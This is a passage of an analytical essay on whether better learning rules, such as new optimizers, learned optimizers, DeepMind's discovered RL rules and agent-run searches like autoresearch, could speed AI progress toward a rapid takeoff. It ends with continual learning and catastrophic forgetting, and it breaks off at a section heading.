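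The optimizer is the easiest part to replace. Adam, still widely used after more than a decade, keeps running averages of each weight's gradients and of their squares to give each weight its own step size. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts a whole matrix of weights together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Another method of credit assignment could replace backpropagation, such as one that adjusts each connection using only nearby signals.

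The objective, which defines what counts as an error, could change too. An AI could learn to predict the results of its actions instead of the next word, and then practise inside those predictions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) describes Dreamer 4, a system that learned to simulate the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It learned to find diamonds by practising only in its own simulation, and did much better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. The most radical option is to replace the whole approach, perhaps with something closer to what the brain does.

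### Shifting the curve or steepening it

A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as training computation grows. Some error always remains, because nothing could predict every next word. The rest, the reducible error, roughly follows

reducible error = A × C^(−α)

where C is the computation. With α = 0.05, halving the reducible error takes 2^20 times as much computation, or about a million times. With α = 0.10, it takes 2^10 times as much, or about a thousand.

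A better learning rule might lower A, which shifts the curve and saves the same proportion of computation at every size. Or it might raise α, which makes the curve steeper, so the saving grows as computation increases. The table gives computation as a multiple of the amount at which a steeper rule performs the same as the old one.

| Computation used with the new rule | Multiplier from a twofold shift | Multiplier if α rises from 0.05 to 0.055 | Multiplier if α rises from 0.05 to 0.10 |
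|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 1,000,000,000 |

So far, better optimizers seem to shift the scaling curve without making it steeper. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) compares AdamW (a common version of Adam), Muon and a modified Muon, and finds an exponent of about 0.05 for all three. To reach a given error, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much computation as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified version. Two other comparisons suggest the same. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) gets tighter and more stable fits for five optimizers by assuming they share the same exponents. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) measures error against training data for seven optimizers, and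 finds that the best choice lowers the curve without changing its slope.

The size of the shift is less certain. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists one result in which Muon needed only 52% of AdamW's computation at large scale, and another in which the advantage of Muon and a similar optimizer shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. Curves fitted in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) predict that Muon will do worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. That prediction is fragile because the errors predicted by the two curves at that size differ by only about 0.002, which is less than the typical error of either fit.

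A twofold saving equals about seven and a half months of progress at the threefold yearly pace. It would be a one-time gain, supplying one of the nine doublings that a rapid takeoff needs. A slight steepening could be worth more in the long run but would be hard to detect. Over a thousandfold range of computation, an exponent of 0.055 gains only a factor of 2 over an exponent of 0.05, and differences in tuning could easily hide that.

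### What past progress consisted of

Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency has grown 3 to 6 times a year, and attribute most of this growth to many small changes that add up. In a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 times a year when later training stages are included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He doubts that new algorithms explain this growth. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so growth of 10 times a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient, yet their designs don't look that different.

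In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of a gain estimated by Ho and other researchers, who found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped, so all of them together came to 7.9 times, rather than the 21.7 times that multiplying the separate results would give.

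The paper then compares models of different sizes. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and keep a running memory. The Transformer replaced them, and it compares all the words in its context directly. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The paper extrapolates this gap to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, its trend estimate for notable models in 2023, and gets a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to an early Transformer. The largest training runs of the time used far more computation than that.

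The other large change was a correction to the recipe for dividing computation between a bigger model and more data. It gave a 3.7-fold gain at that size and almost none in small runs. The remaining changes together gave a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying all the gains gives about 3,360, or nearly twelve doublings, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of those doublings.

Neither of these changed the update step. The Transformer is a new architecture, trained by the same backpropagation as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compared Adam with plain gradient descent and found that Adam's advantage was roughly the same at every size they tested. So the record contains little direct evidence that better update rules can drive fast progress, though this may be partly because researchers have looked harder for gains elsewhere.

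The result also means that a yearly rate of software progress depends on the baseline design and on how much training runs grow. If a laboratory invents nothing for several years but keeps training larger Transformers, its software appears to improve every year relative to an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. It shows no improvement over last year's Transformer. Forethought, using a larger estimate of the total gain, calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew. If every run had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would still have come from the switch to the Transformer.

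These figures rest on a long extrapolation, so a small error in either slope would change the result a great deal. The Transformers had at most 29 million weights, and Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the amount at which the factor of 352 applies. Even if the figures are right, their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain.

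Better data probably fills some of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The newest data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and the newest recipe gave 3.7. However, the tests were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, and careful data selection helps small models more because they have less capacity to waste. Patel and Han also think that many recipe changes were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, which small experiments would not reveal.

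### The argument from the brain

Brains seem to have a better learning rule than AI models do, which is one reason to expect more from such rules even if they have contributed little so far. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who takes in about 2,000 words an hour encounters some 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly a hundred thousand to a million times as many.

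The difference in energy is also large. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 3 megawatt-hours over eighteen years. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. If each chip did 10^14 useful operations a second on 400 watts, which is realistic for the data-centre chips of 2022, the run used about 22,000 megawatt-hours, roughly 7,000 times as much as the brain. But neurons and chips are such different hardware that this gap is only weak evidence about learning rules.

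Comparing computation would be more useful. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, discusses this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). One reader of the essay estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, which would have cost roughly $200,000 to run in 2025. Forethought mentions 10^26 operations for current training runs, about 300 times as many. A learning rule that closed the whole gap would provide eight of the nine doublings for a rapid takeoff.

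Nobody knows how much computation a brain does. It has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal counts as one operation, the total is about 10^14 operations a second, which a good gaming graphics card can match. But researchers who built a detailed simulation of a single neuron needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to reproduce its behaviour. If the brain makes use of all that detail, its computation could be orders of magnitude higher, and its apparent advantage over AI might disappear. Byrnes thinks most of the detail isn't useful for computation. He notes that engineers describe a transistor with a 22-parameter physical model, though in a computer it only has to switch on and off.

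### Does the gap in data survive a fair comparison?

Evolution gave people a head start, but it can't have supplied a trained brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and fits in less than a gigabyte, whereas a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Patel suggests that evolution instead found good settings and objectives for learning. If so, AI developers would still have to find comparable ones, which would count as part of a better learning rule.

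Experience within a lifetime also matters. A teenager who learns to drive in twenty or thirty hours already knows how objects move and what other people are likely to do. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites an experiment in which psychologists disguised the familiar features of a video game, such as its ladders and monsters. Players took more than twenty minutes to finish the disguised game, compared with under two for the original. Byrnes accepts that teenagers bring prior knowledge to driving, but replies that no existing algorithm could learn to drive in thirty hours after eighteen years' worth of videos, books and virtual worlds. The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of a current method could match a human driver after about two years of varied driving.

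The senses provide a great deal of data that a count of words leaves out. By the essay's estimate, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a frontier text collection contains. Patel and Byrnes both object that people who are born blind, or who are both deaf and blind, have had far less of this data and are just as intelligent. This seems to me a serious objection to any account that relies on sensory data.

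Size may explain a little more. If a synapse corresponds to a weight, the brain is about 15 times as large as the rumoured size of Claude Mythos, and larger models need less data. The usual formula limits how far this can go:

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, and E is the error that more weights and data can't remove. An infinitely large model would eliminate only the middle term. It could then reach the same total error with less data, because the last term could grow by the amount the middle term had contributed. Patel finds that, with the standard constants, this would cut the data needed by only about a factor of ten.

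Some of the remaining gap can be closed with more computation. EfficientZero V2, a system that plans ahead in a learned model and repeatedly retrains on old experience, beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play in each. It did this by using much more computation for each moment of play. That is useful to a robotics company with few recordings, but it may not help a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, because a method that needs a tenth of the data but ten times the computation per example uses the same total computation.

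A few methods save both. In one experiment, training briefly on abstract patterns generated by simple rules, before any real text, made later language training converge 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. A new optimizer gives a gain of about the same size.

### Is the brain's rule better than backpropagation?

The brain's learning rule is unknown, but it is almost certainly not backpropagation. In the toy model, backpropagation needed the exact value of the second weight to update the first. A biological synapse has no obvious way to get information about the strength of connections further along, and the brain doesn't seem to stop, send errors backwards through the same connections, and update them all at the same time.

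Neuroscientists have proposed several rules that avoid these requirements. In predictive coding, for example, each layer predicts the activity of another and adjusts to reduce its local error. In the brain, such rules have to work with slow, noisy parts that mostly communicate with their neighbours. Chips don't have those limits, and running these rules on them tends to require repeated passes or additional networks before each update. None has matched backpropagation with Adam on large models.

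This evidence covers only the candidate rules, and the brain's actual rule could be better than all of them. Still, if the brain does learn more efficiently, its objectives, wiring and use of imagined experience are more likely reasons than a better learning rule. Byrnes doesn't base his case on a better optimizer.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as one general learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The genome that specifies it is small, yet humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets with the same cortical design. He expects that once researchers understand the algorithm, human-level AI will need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides, even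 for training from scratch.

He also expects superintelligence to follow soon after the new kind of AI first does anything impressive. He guesses that it would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research, and between zero and two calendar years. Recursive self-improvement could shorten this, but the jump to superintelligence would happen without it, because an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already have the general ability that makes it dangerous.

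His main reason is that this kind of AI would not begin by imitating people. Language models became useful early because they could reproduce patterns in human writing. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at Go. Nobody would pay it much attention until it could do things that language models couldn't, and by then most of the hard work would be done.

Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain ordinary research tools now looks weak. Genewein and colleagues list recent results by AI systems, including faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. These results make it more likely that language models would help find a more efficient learning algorithm, or would reach superintelligence before one is found. They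 don't refute the argument from the brain, since such an algorithm could exist whatever language models achieve.

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replies that before anyone has the complete algorithm, someone will have an inefficient part of it and will run it on a huge cluster or combine it with a language model. He expects a much larger system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before superintelligence fits on a gaming graphics card. He estimates that even in Go, going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one took around 30 to 300 times more computation.

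Byrnes answers that early versions may exist without doing anything that language models can't already do. He also asks what would hold the new approach back for years once it was working. Greenblatt answers that an early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match a top expert, and that removing this inefficiency would take time. I think Greenblatt's scenario is more likely, because companies now own enough chips to make a very inefficient version worth running.

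### One insight or many

The disagreement resembles an older one between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson held that intelligence, like most technology, comes from many small innovations, so no single project could get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights might matter much more, and pointed to how little the human brain differs from a chimpanzee's.

Another reader of Byrnes's essay supported Hanson's side by arguing that evolution improves things in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should contain many separate innovations. If there are twenty, researchers who have found eight should already have something that works. But people don't have to follow evolution's order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though its inventors had working engines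 at every stage. One of the twenty could also be worth far more than all the others.

The history of language models gives some support to both sides. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer, have improved training efficiency by less than ten times since 2018, or about 30% a year. He concludes that people get close to the limit of a new approach quite quickly. If so, the next approach would not be slowed down by the need for a long series of improvements. But much of the progress since 2018 came from years of work on data, which fits Hanson's picture well. Byrnes replies that brain-like AI would not depend on training data in the same way.

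The Transformer was about as close to a single decisive insight as the field has had, but it did not produce a sudden jump. Its advantage over the LSTM was modest in small runs and grew over several years as companies built larger clusters. A similar discovery now could be run on large clusters from the start, because they have already been built. In Forethought's hypothetical, where nobody thinks of the Transformer until 2026, even a badly made one might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM in its first large run.

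## Have AI systems found better learning rules, and how large were the gains?

Researchers have used computers to search for learning rules since the 1990s. Several searches have produced rules that beat human-designed ones on small models, but very few of those rules have proved useful on large ones. Most progress in AI has not come from these searches. Weston and Foerster (2025) note in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that the systems of the 2010s improved by changing their weights while the update rule mostly stayed the same.

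### Two ways to search

One way to find a better learning rule is to make the rule itself a neural network and train it in two loops. In the inner loop, the network trains an ordinary model by choosing each change to the model's weights. The outer loop measures how well the model performs and adjusts the network so that the next model performs better. Researchers call the outer loop meta-training and the finished network a learned optimizer.

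The simplest version learns only one number, the step size. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 1, and its error is half the square of the weight, so the gradient equals the weight. Ten steps of plain gradient descent reduce the weight to 0.35 with a step size of 0.1, and to 0.11 with a step size of 0.2. The outer loop compares the two results and raises the step size. A learned optimizer has many adjustable numbers and can use other information besides the gradient, such as averages of past gradients.

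Meta-training takes a lot of computation because every measurement involves training a model, so researchers mostly use small models and short runs. This can hide serious flaws. With a step size of 2.01, the weight in the example overshoots zero and grows by 1% at every step. The growth is hard to notice after ten steps, but after a thousand the weight is more than 20,000 times its starting size.

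The other way is to write the update rule as a few lines of code and search for better versions. The search makes random changes to the code, tests each version by training small models, and keeps the versions that work best. People can read the resulting code and often simplify it.

### Learned optimizers, from handwritten digits to VeLO

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, used a small LSTM as the optimizer. It updated each weight separately, using the history of that weight's gradients. In one test, it trained a network with 20 hidden units for 100 steps to recognise handwritten digits, and it beat Adam and three other standard optimizers. It stayed ahead when the researchers doubled the number of units, added a second layer, or let training run for 200 steps. But it no longer worked when they changed the activation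 function, the formula that turns each unit's input into its output, whereas Adam works with either function.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google, 2022) tried to solve this problem by scaling up meta-training. The team generated a huge variety of tasks, which included training image models, small language models and other learned optimizers, and used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (TPUs are Google's AI chips). On 83 small test tasks, the resulting optimizer needed no tuning and always trained faster than Adam with a tuned step size. It was more than four times as fast on about half the tasks, and more than 16 times as fast on 14% of them.

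These gains did not carry over to large models. VeLO did worse than standard optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned version of Adafactor, a relative of Adam. Its performance also declined as runs approached 200,000 steps, the length of the longest runs in its meta-training.

An independent test was less favourable even at moderate sizes. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five standard optimizers on four tasks from a public benchmark. VeLO was no faster overall, even though the standard optimizers ran at their default settings. It also needed some tuning, because the user has to enter the length of the run in advance. To reach the target error in time, VeLO needed this setting to be 75% of the full length on a task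 of predicting clicks on adverts, and the full length on another task.

### Searching over programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, started their search from programs with three empty functions, one to set up a model, one to make predictions and one to learn. Random mutations filled these functions with basic mathematical operations. In every cycle, the search picked a few programs at random, copied the best one, mutated the copy and deleted the oldest program in the population.

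When the researchers allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs, the search produced its own version of backpropagation. A harder test allowed many more operations and used 10,000 processes for about five days. The best program told two kinds of image apart 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a tuned two-layer network trained by gradient descent. So the search mostly rediscovered known ideas and added a small gain on an easy task. The search in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) also rediscovered a standard method, temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction of reward using a later one.

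Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) got more useful results in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* by starting their search from AdamW. They tested each candidate on a small model for up to 20 minutes on a single chip, and the whole project took about 3,000 chip-days. Evolutionary search was essential, since a random search through more than two million programs found nothing as good as AdamW.

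The main difficulty was that candidate programs often kept improving on the small test models while getting worse on models that needed about 500 times as much computation. The researchers therefore tested promising ones on tasks 10 times larger, then tested the survivors on tasks 100 times larger. They also removed lines of code that made little difference. The result was Lion, an optimizer simpler than AdamW. Lion blends the current gradient with a running average of past ones and keeps only the sign of the result, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount, apart from weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Lion also uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two.

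Lion cut the computation needed to pretrain some image models to as little as a fifth. It also trained an image generator up to 2.3 times as fast, and small language models 1.5 to 2 times as fast. But when Chen and colleagues trained three language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on a much larger text collection, Lion and Adafactor gave the same prediction error throughout training, though the Lion models scored slightly higher on later tests of ability. Google used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on search adverts, but AdamW remained the usual choice for language models.

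*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) gives some independent support for Lion's main idea. It describes another evolutionary search that arrived at sign-based updates, although that search kept parts of Adam and used training runs of only 500 steps. The agreement suggests that the idea is sound, but it may also mean that these searches tend to find the same few ideas close to Adam.

### The reinforcement learning rule from Google DeepMind

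A reinforcement learning rule has to specify more than an optimizer does, including what the agent should predict and how the update should use the prediction. In most human-designed rules, the agent predicts how much reward it will eventually receive, and the update makes an action more likely if it turned out better than predicted. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) showed that a search could find both what to predict and how to use it. The search used only toy environments, yet the rule it found worked reasonably well on Atari games.

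A larger project followed, with results published in *Nature*. The project's web page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. A large population of agents plays many different games. Each agent outputs probabilities for its next action and a set of extra predictions with no assigned meaning. The learning rule is a single network shared by all the agents. It takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and calculates targets for the agent's outputs. The agent then changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets.

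The outer loop measures how much reward the agents earn after these updates. It then works backwards through the updates to find how changing the shared network would have increased the reward. The shared network starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from it. By the end, some of the extra predictions had come to forecast large rewards, and others forecast how uncertain the agent would be about its next actions.

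The search therefore changed what the agents are trained to predict and how they use their rewards, but backpropagation and the optimizer still turn the targets into changes to the weights.

Oh and colleagues first ran the search on 57 Atari games, which produced a rule called Disco57. They tested it on two collections of games not used in that search: ProcGen, which has program-generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both collections to the search and obtained Disco103. They tested both rules on three games that had not been used to find either one: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In each test they froze the rule and used it to train new agents from scratch.

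On these benchmarks, the discovered rules beat the best human-designed ones or performed competitively with them. They also worked for agents with much larger networks than those in the search, and the rules improved as the researchers added more games. Learned optimizers, by contrast, have mostly gotten worse as models grew larger than those used in meta-training.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a later paper by an independent researcher, reports that the search for Disco103 used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. Disco57 reached its best version after about 600 million steps in each game, or 34 billion in total. The usual Atari test trains an agent for 200 million steps in each game, so the search used about as much experience as three ordinary runs. It used more computation per step because it also had to work backwards through the agents' updates.

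Gaspard also ran the released Disco103 rule on six tasks that differed from the original ones. The agents were small networks that received short lists of numbers instead of images, and they trained for only 4 million steps. Disco103 beat DQN, a human-designed algorithm from 2015, on two tasks and lost on the other four. On Breakout it scored 1.55 on average, barely above the 1.42 of an untrained rule, while DQN scored 9.18. The test was small, with five agents per task, and the settings may not have suited the rule, but it suggests that Disco103 is less general than its results on the larger games imply.

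Gaspard's main experiment was a new search that used little compute, about 616 GPU-hours, and replaced human-designed games with randomly generated neural networks. The resulting rule did better than an untrained one on all 26 test games but worse than DQN on 25. Limited compute may explain some of the gap with DQN, since the search used less than 1% as many steps as Disco57's.

A rule like this could matter a lot for language models because reinforcement learning now takes up so much of their training computation. But the published tests all used games, in which a program keeps score and the agent can play millions of times. Nobody has published evidence that Disco103 can improve the training of a large language model.

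### Agents that tune training runs

Newer searches use a language model instead of a random process to propose the changes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to rewrite a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. One target was a low-level routine, called a kernel, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster on average, which shortened the training run by about 1%.

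A 23% increase in speed cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that saved 1% of the run's total time, the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the run, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%. At the threefold yearly pace, a saving of 1% equals roughly three days of software progress. The faster kernel is also not a better learning rule, because the model makes the same updates as before, only sooner.

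Other experiments let agents change anything in a small training run. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible. In 2025 researchers at Meta and elsewhere turned its history into a benchmark with 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the code for one record and had to match the improvement in the next. Agents at the time struggled, even with detailed hints about what the human record-holder had changed. In METR's more recent NanoGPT test, agents made improvements of their own before they stalled.

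In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a simple program in which an agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the error has fallen, and tries again. After roughly two days it had found about 20 useful changes. Karpathy then applied them to a model with twice as many layers, which cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

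This corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.12, or a little over five weeks of ordinary software progress. That is a good result for two days of unattended work, and the changes carried over to a somewhat larger model. But many of them were better settings for existing methods, such as the averaging rates in AdamW, and a training script has a limited number of badly chosen settings to correct.

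Later in 2026, researchers applied this kind of search directly to learning rules. *OPTScientist* (2026) uses a group of agents to write optimizer programs for pretraining Transformers, and *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses language models to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms. Unlike random mutation, a language model can draw on published research and propose a sensible change to several lines at once, so it should need far fewer attempts than the Lion search, which tried hundreds of thousands of programs. Each promising attempt still needs testing on larger models.

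### Do the gains survive at scale?

Any discovered rule now has to beat Muon, an optimizer designed by people. Keller Jordan and others introduced it in 2024, and it first drew attention by speeding up training in the NanoGPT speedrun. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large language models trained with it. No optimizer found by automated search has a comparable record.

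Even Muon's advantage over AdamW, usually put at about twofold, may be smaller. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues studied why many new optimizers had seemed 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. One reason was that researchers had tuned their own optimizer more carefully than the one they compared it with. In one widely used recipe, correcting AdamW's step size alone made it twice as fast. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer with equal care, the best ones, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. That smaller gain equals about a month of software progress.

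Other measurements have been more favorable to Muon, and companies would have little reason to switch to it for their most expensive training runs if it saved them nothing. But the comparison casts doubt on any claim that a discovered rule is better when the evidence comes from small models and a lightly tuned AdamW.

Recent learned optimizers have at least become stable on larger models. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) needed only 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training, on networks that classified images of 8 by 8 pixels. The user chooses the step size, and Celo2 rescales every update to a standard size, so the learned network controls only the update's direction. This removes the kind of flaw in the single-weight example, where steps that were slightly too large made the error grow. Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the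 networks in its meta-training. It did better than AdamW and VeLO, and about as well as Muon.

Some of Celo2's performance comes from a method of evening out each update that it borrows from Muon. When Moudgil and colleagues left that step out, the optimizer still worked but performed less well.

In July 2026, Huang, Thérien and colleagues improved on Celo2 with a new method of meta-training (*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*). Normally each practice run starts with a new, random model, so the optimizer gets much less practice at the later stages of training, where it tends to fail. Huang and colleagues saved models partway through training and often started practice runs from those. They also had the learned optimizer begin by imitating a human-designed one (Muon in the strongest version), and then gradually rewarded it for getting better results.

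The improved optimizer took less than 7 GPU-hours to meta-train. It beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon beat it on a model with 1.3 billion weights. The largest model also trained on less than half as much text per weight, so size may not be the only reason why Muon did better there.

VeLO, Lion and this optimizer all lost their advantage on larger language models, probably partly because a search selects whatever works on the small models it uses for testing, including tricks that work only there. But Muon did not come from such a search, and Wen and colleagues saw its advantage shrink too. AdamW may simply be harder to improve on in large runs than in small ones.

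The public record could also be out of date. A company that found a much better rule would have good reason to keep it secret, and today's strongest models are far better at research than those used in AlphaEvolve or the early speedrun tests.

### Has any discovered rule helped to find the next one?

A better optimizer could in principle speed up the search for the next one. Meta-training involves training thousands of small models, and its outer loop also needs an optimizer. Researchers have tried several times to use a learned optimizer in the outer loop.

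Early results were mildly encouraging. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), a learned optimizer trained a new one about as well as tuned Adam did for the first 10,000 steps, but the results got worse after that. *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021) describes optimizers that started random and trained themselves, so that each improvement sped up later learning. The paper presents this as one of the first examples of machine learning in a positive feedback loop.

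In the most ambitious attempt, Metz and colleagues used about 4,000 machines to repeat VeLO's meta-training with VeLO itself as the optimizer in the outer loop. The new optimizer improved at first and soon matched tuned Adam on more than half of the test tasks, but the attempt failed when training became unstable after about 500 outer steps. VeLO successfully trained an older, simpler learned optimizer, but the researchers concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach".

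The newer projects also still use human-designed optimizers to search for new learning rules. Huang and colleagues used AdamW for the outer loop, and Gaspard used Adam, which is more than a decade old.

The compute needed for the search has nevertheless fallen a great deal. VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million chip-hours, more than half a million times as many as Celo2 needed, although the chips were different. People achieved this by simplifying the optimizer and the way they trained it.

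AlphaEvolve offers the clearest case of a discovery that helps improve the system that made it, because the faster kernel it found helps train the Gemini models it depends on. But if each generation of models costs 1% less to train than the last and nothing else changes, it would take about 70 generations to double training efficiency.

A search for a better optimizer recovers the compute it used sooner when the result is applied to larger training runs. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that the search that produced VeLO used about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3, or roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. An optimizer with a multiplier of 2 halves the compute each run needs, so it would have to be used in 20 runs the size of GPT-3 to save that much. Current training runs use around 10^26 operations, so a multiplier of only 1.1 would save about 9 × 10^24 operations in a single run, three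 times what the search used. VeLO never recovered its compute because it gave no saving on large models.

A company could therefore run far larger searches than any published, if it had a good way to predict which rules will work at full size. Reducing the compute needed for meta-training does little to improve that prediction. An optimizer that trained small models twice as fast might cut a search like Celo2's from 4.5 GPU-hours to a little over two, but checking the result on a model with a billion weights would take far more compute than the search itself.

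## Could copies of a model keep learning on the job and pool what they learn?

Lion, Disco103 and the learned optimizers all work during training, which ends before a model reaches its users. People learn a great deal after they start a job. A model that could do the same would have a further advantage, because a company could run a thousand copies, each in a different job, and combine what they learned.

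### Why released models have fixed weights

AI companies test a model before they release it, and a model that kept changing would no longer be the one they had tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the weights also keeps users from damaging the model. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article on the news site Transformer, points out that hostile users could otherwise teach a model to be racist. Enough updates from well-meaning users would probably also make it forget its earlier training.

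A released model can still learn from its context, which researchers call in-context learning. After seeing a few worked examples of a new task, it can often do the next one, even though its weights haven't changed. The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, reached about two million tokens in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, enough for some 25 novels. But the context disappears when the session ends. To keep information longer, the software around the model saves notes or past chats in a database. It later searches the database and puts the relevant passages into a new context, a method called retrieval.

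In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argues that notes can't replace practice. He imagines a saxophone student who makes one attempt and then leaves written advice for the next student, who has never held the instrument. However good the advice gets, nobody will play well on the first try. He also found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because its session summary left out the reason for the change.

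Others expect note-taking to work well. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better memory and use of long contexts will make it quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that scaling up present systems will be enough to produce learning indistinguishable from that of people.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) measured how much notes help an agent with fixed weights. Without memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts at 97 tasks. A store of lessons from experience raised this to 10.3%, and a store built from instruction raised it to 17.0%. But the share of tasks it solved in all four attempts was 3.1% in every case. The notes helped it sometimes succeed at tasks it had always failed, but they didn't make it reliable.

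### How learning one thing can erase another

Changing the weights might work better than keeping notes, but it can damage what the model already knows. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, which both start at 0. It multiplies each of its two inputs by the matching weight and adds the results. In job A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. Gradient descent raises both weights to 1, which gives the right answer. In job B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Only the first weight affects this answer, so training on job B raises it to 3 and leaves the second weight at 1. The model now gets job B right, but its answer to job A has changed from 2 to 4.

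Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The tiny model could have done both jobs, since weights of 3 and −1 give both right answers. Training on job B didn't reach those weights because it didn't measure the error on job A. If the trainer mixes examples of job A into the training on job B, a method called replay, gradient descent reaches 3 and −1.

Replay also reduces forgetting in language models, but it takes extra computation and someone has to decide which old examples to keep. Another popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. An adapter takes up only as much memory as a short phone video. The Transformer article compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

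### SEAL, test-time training and nested learning

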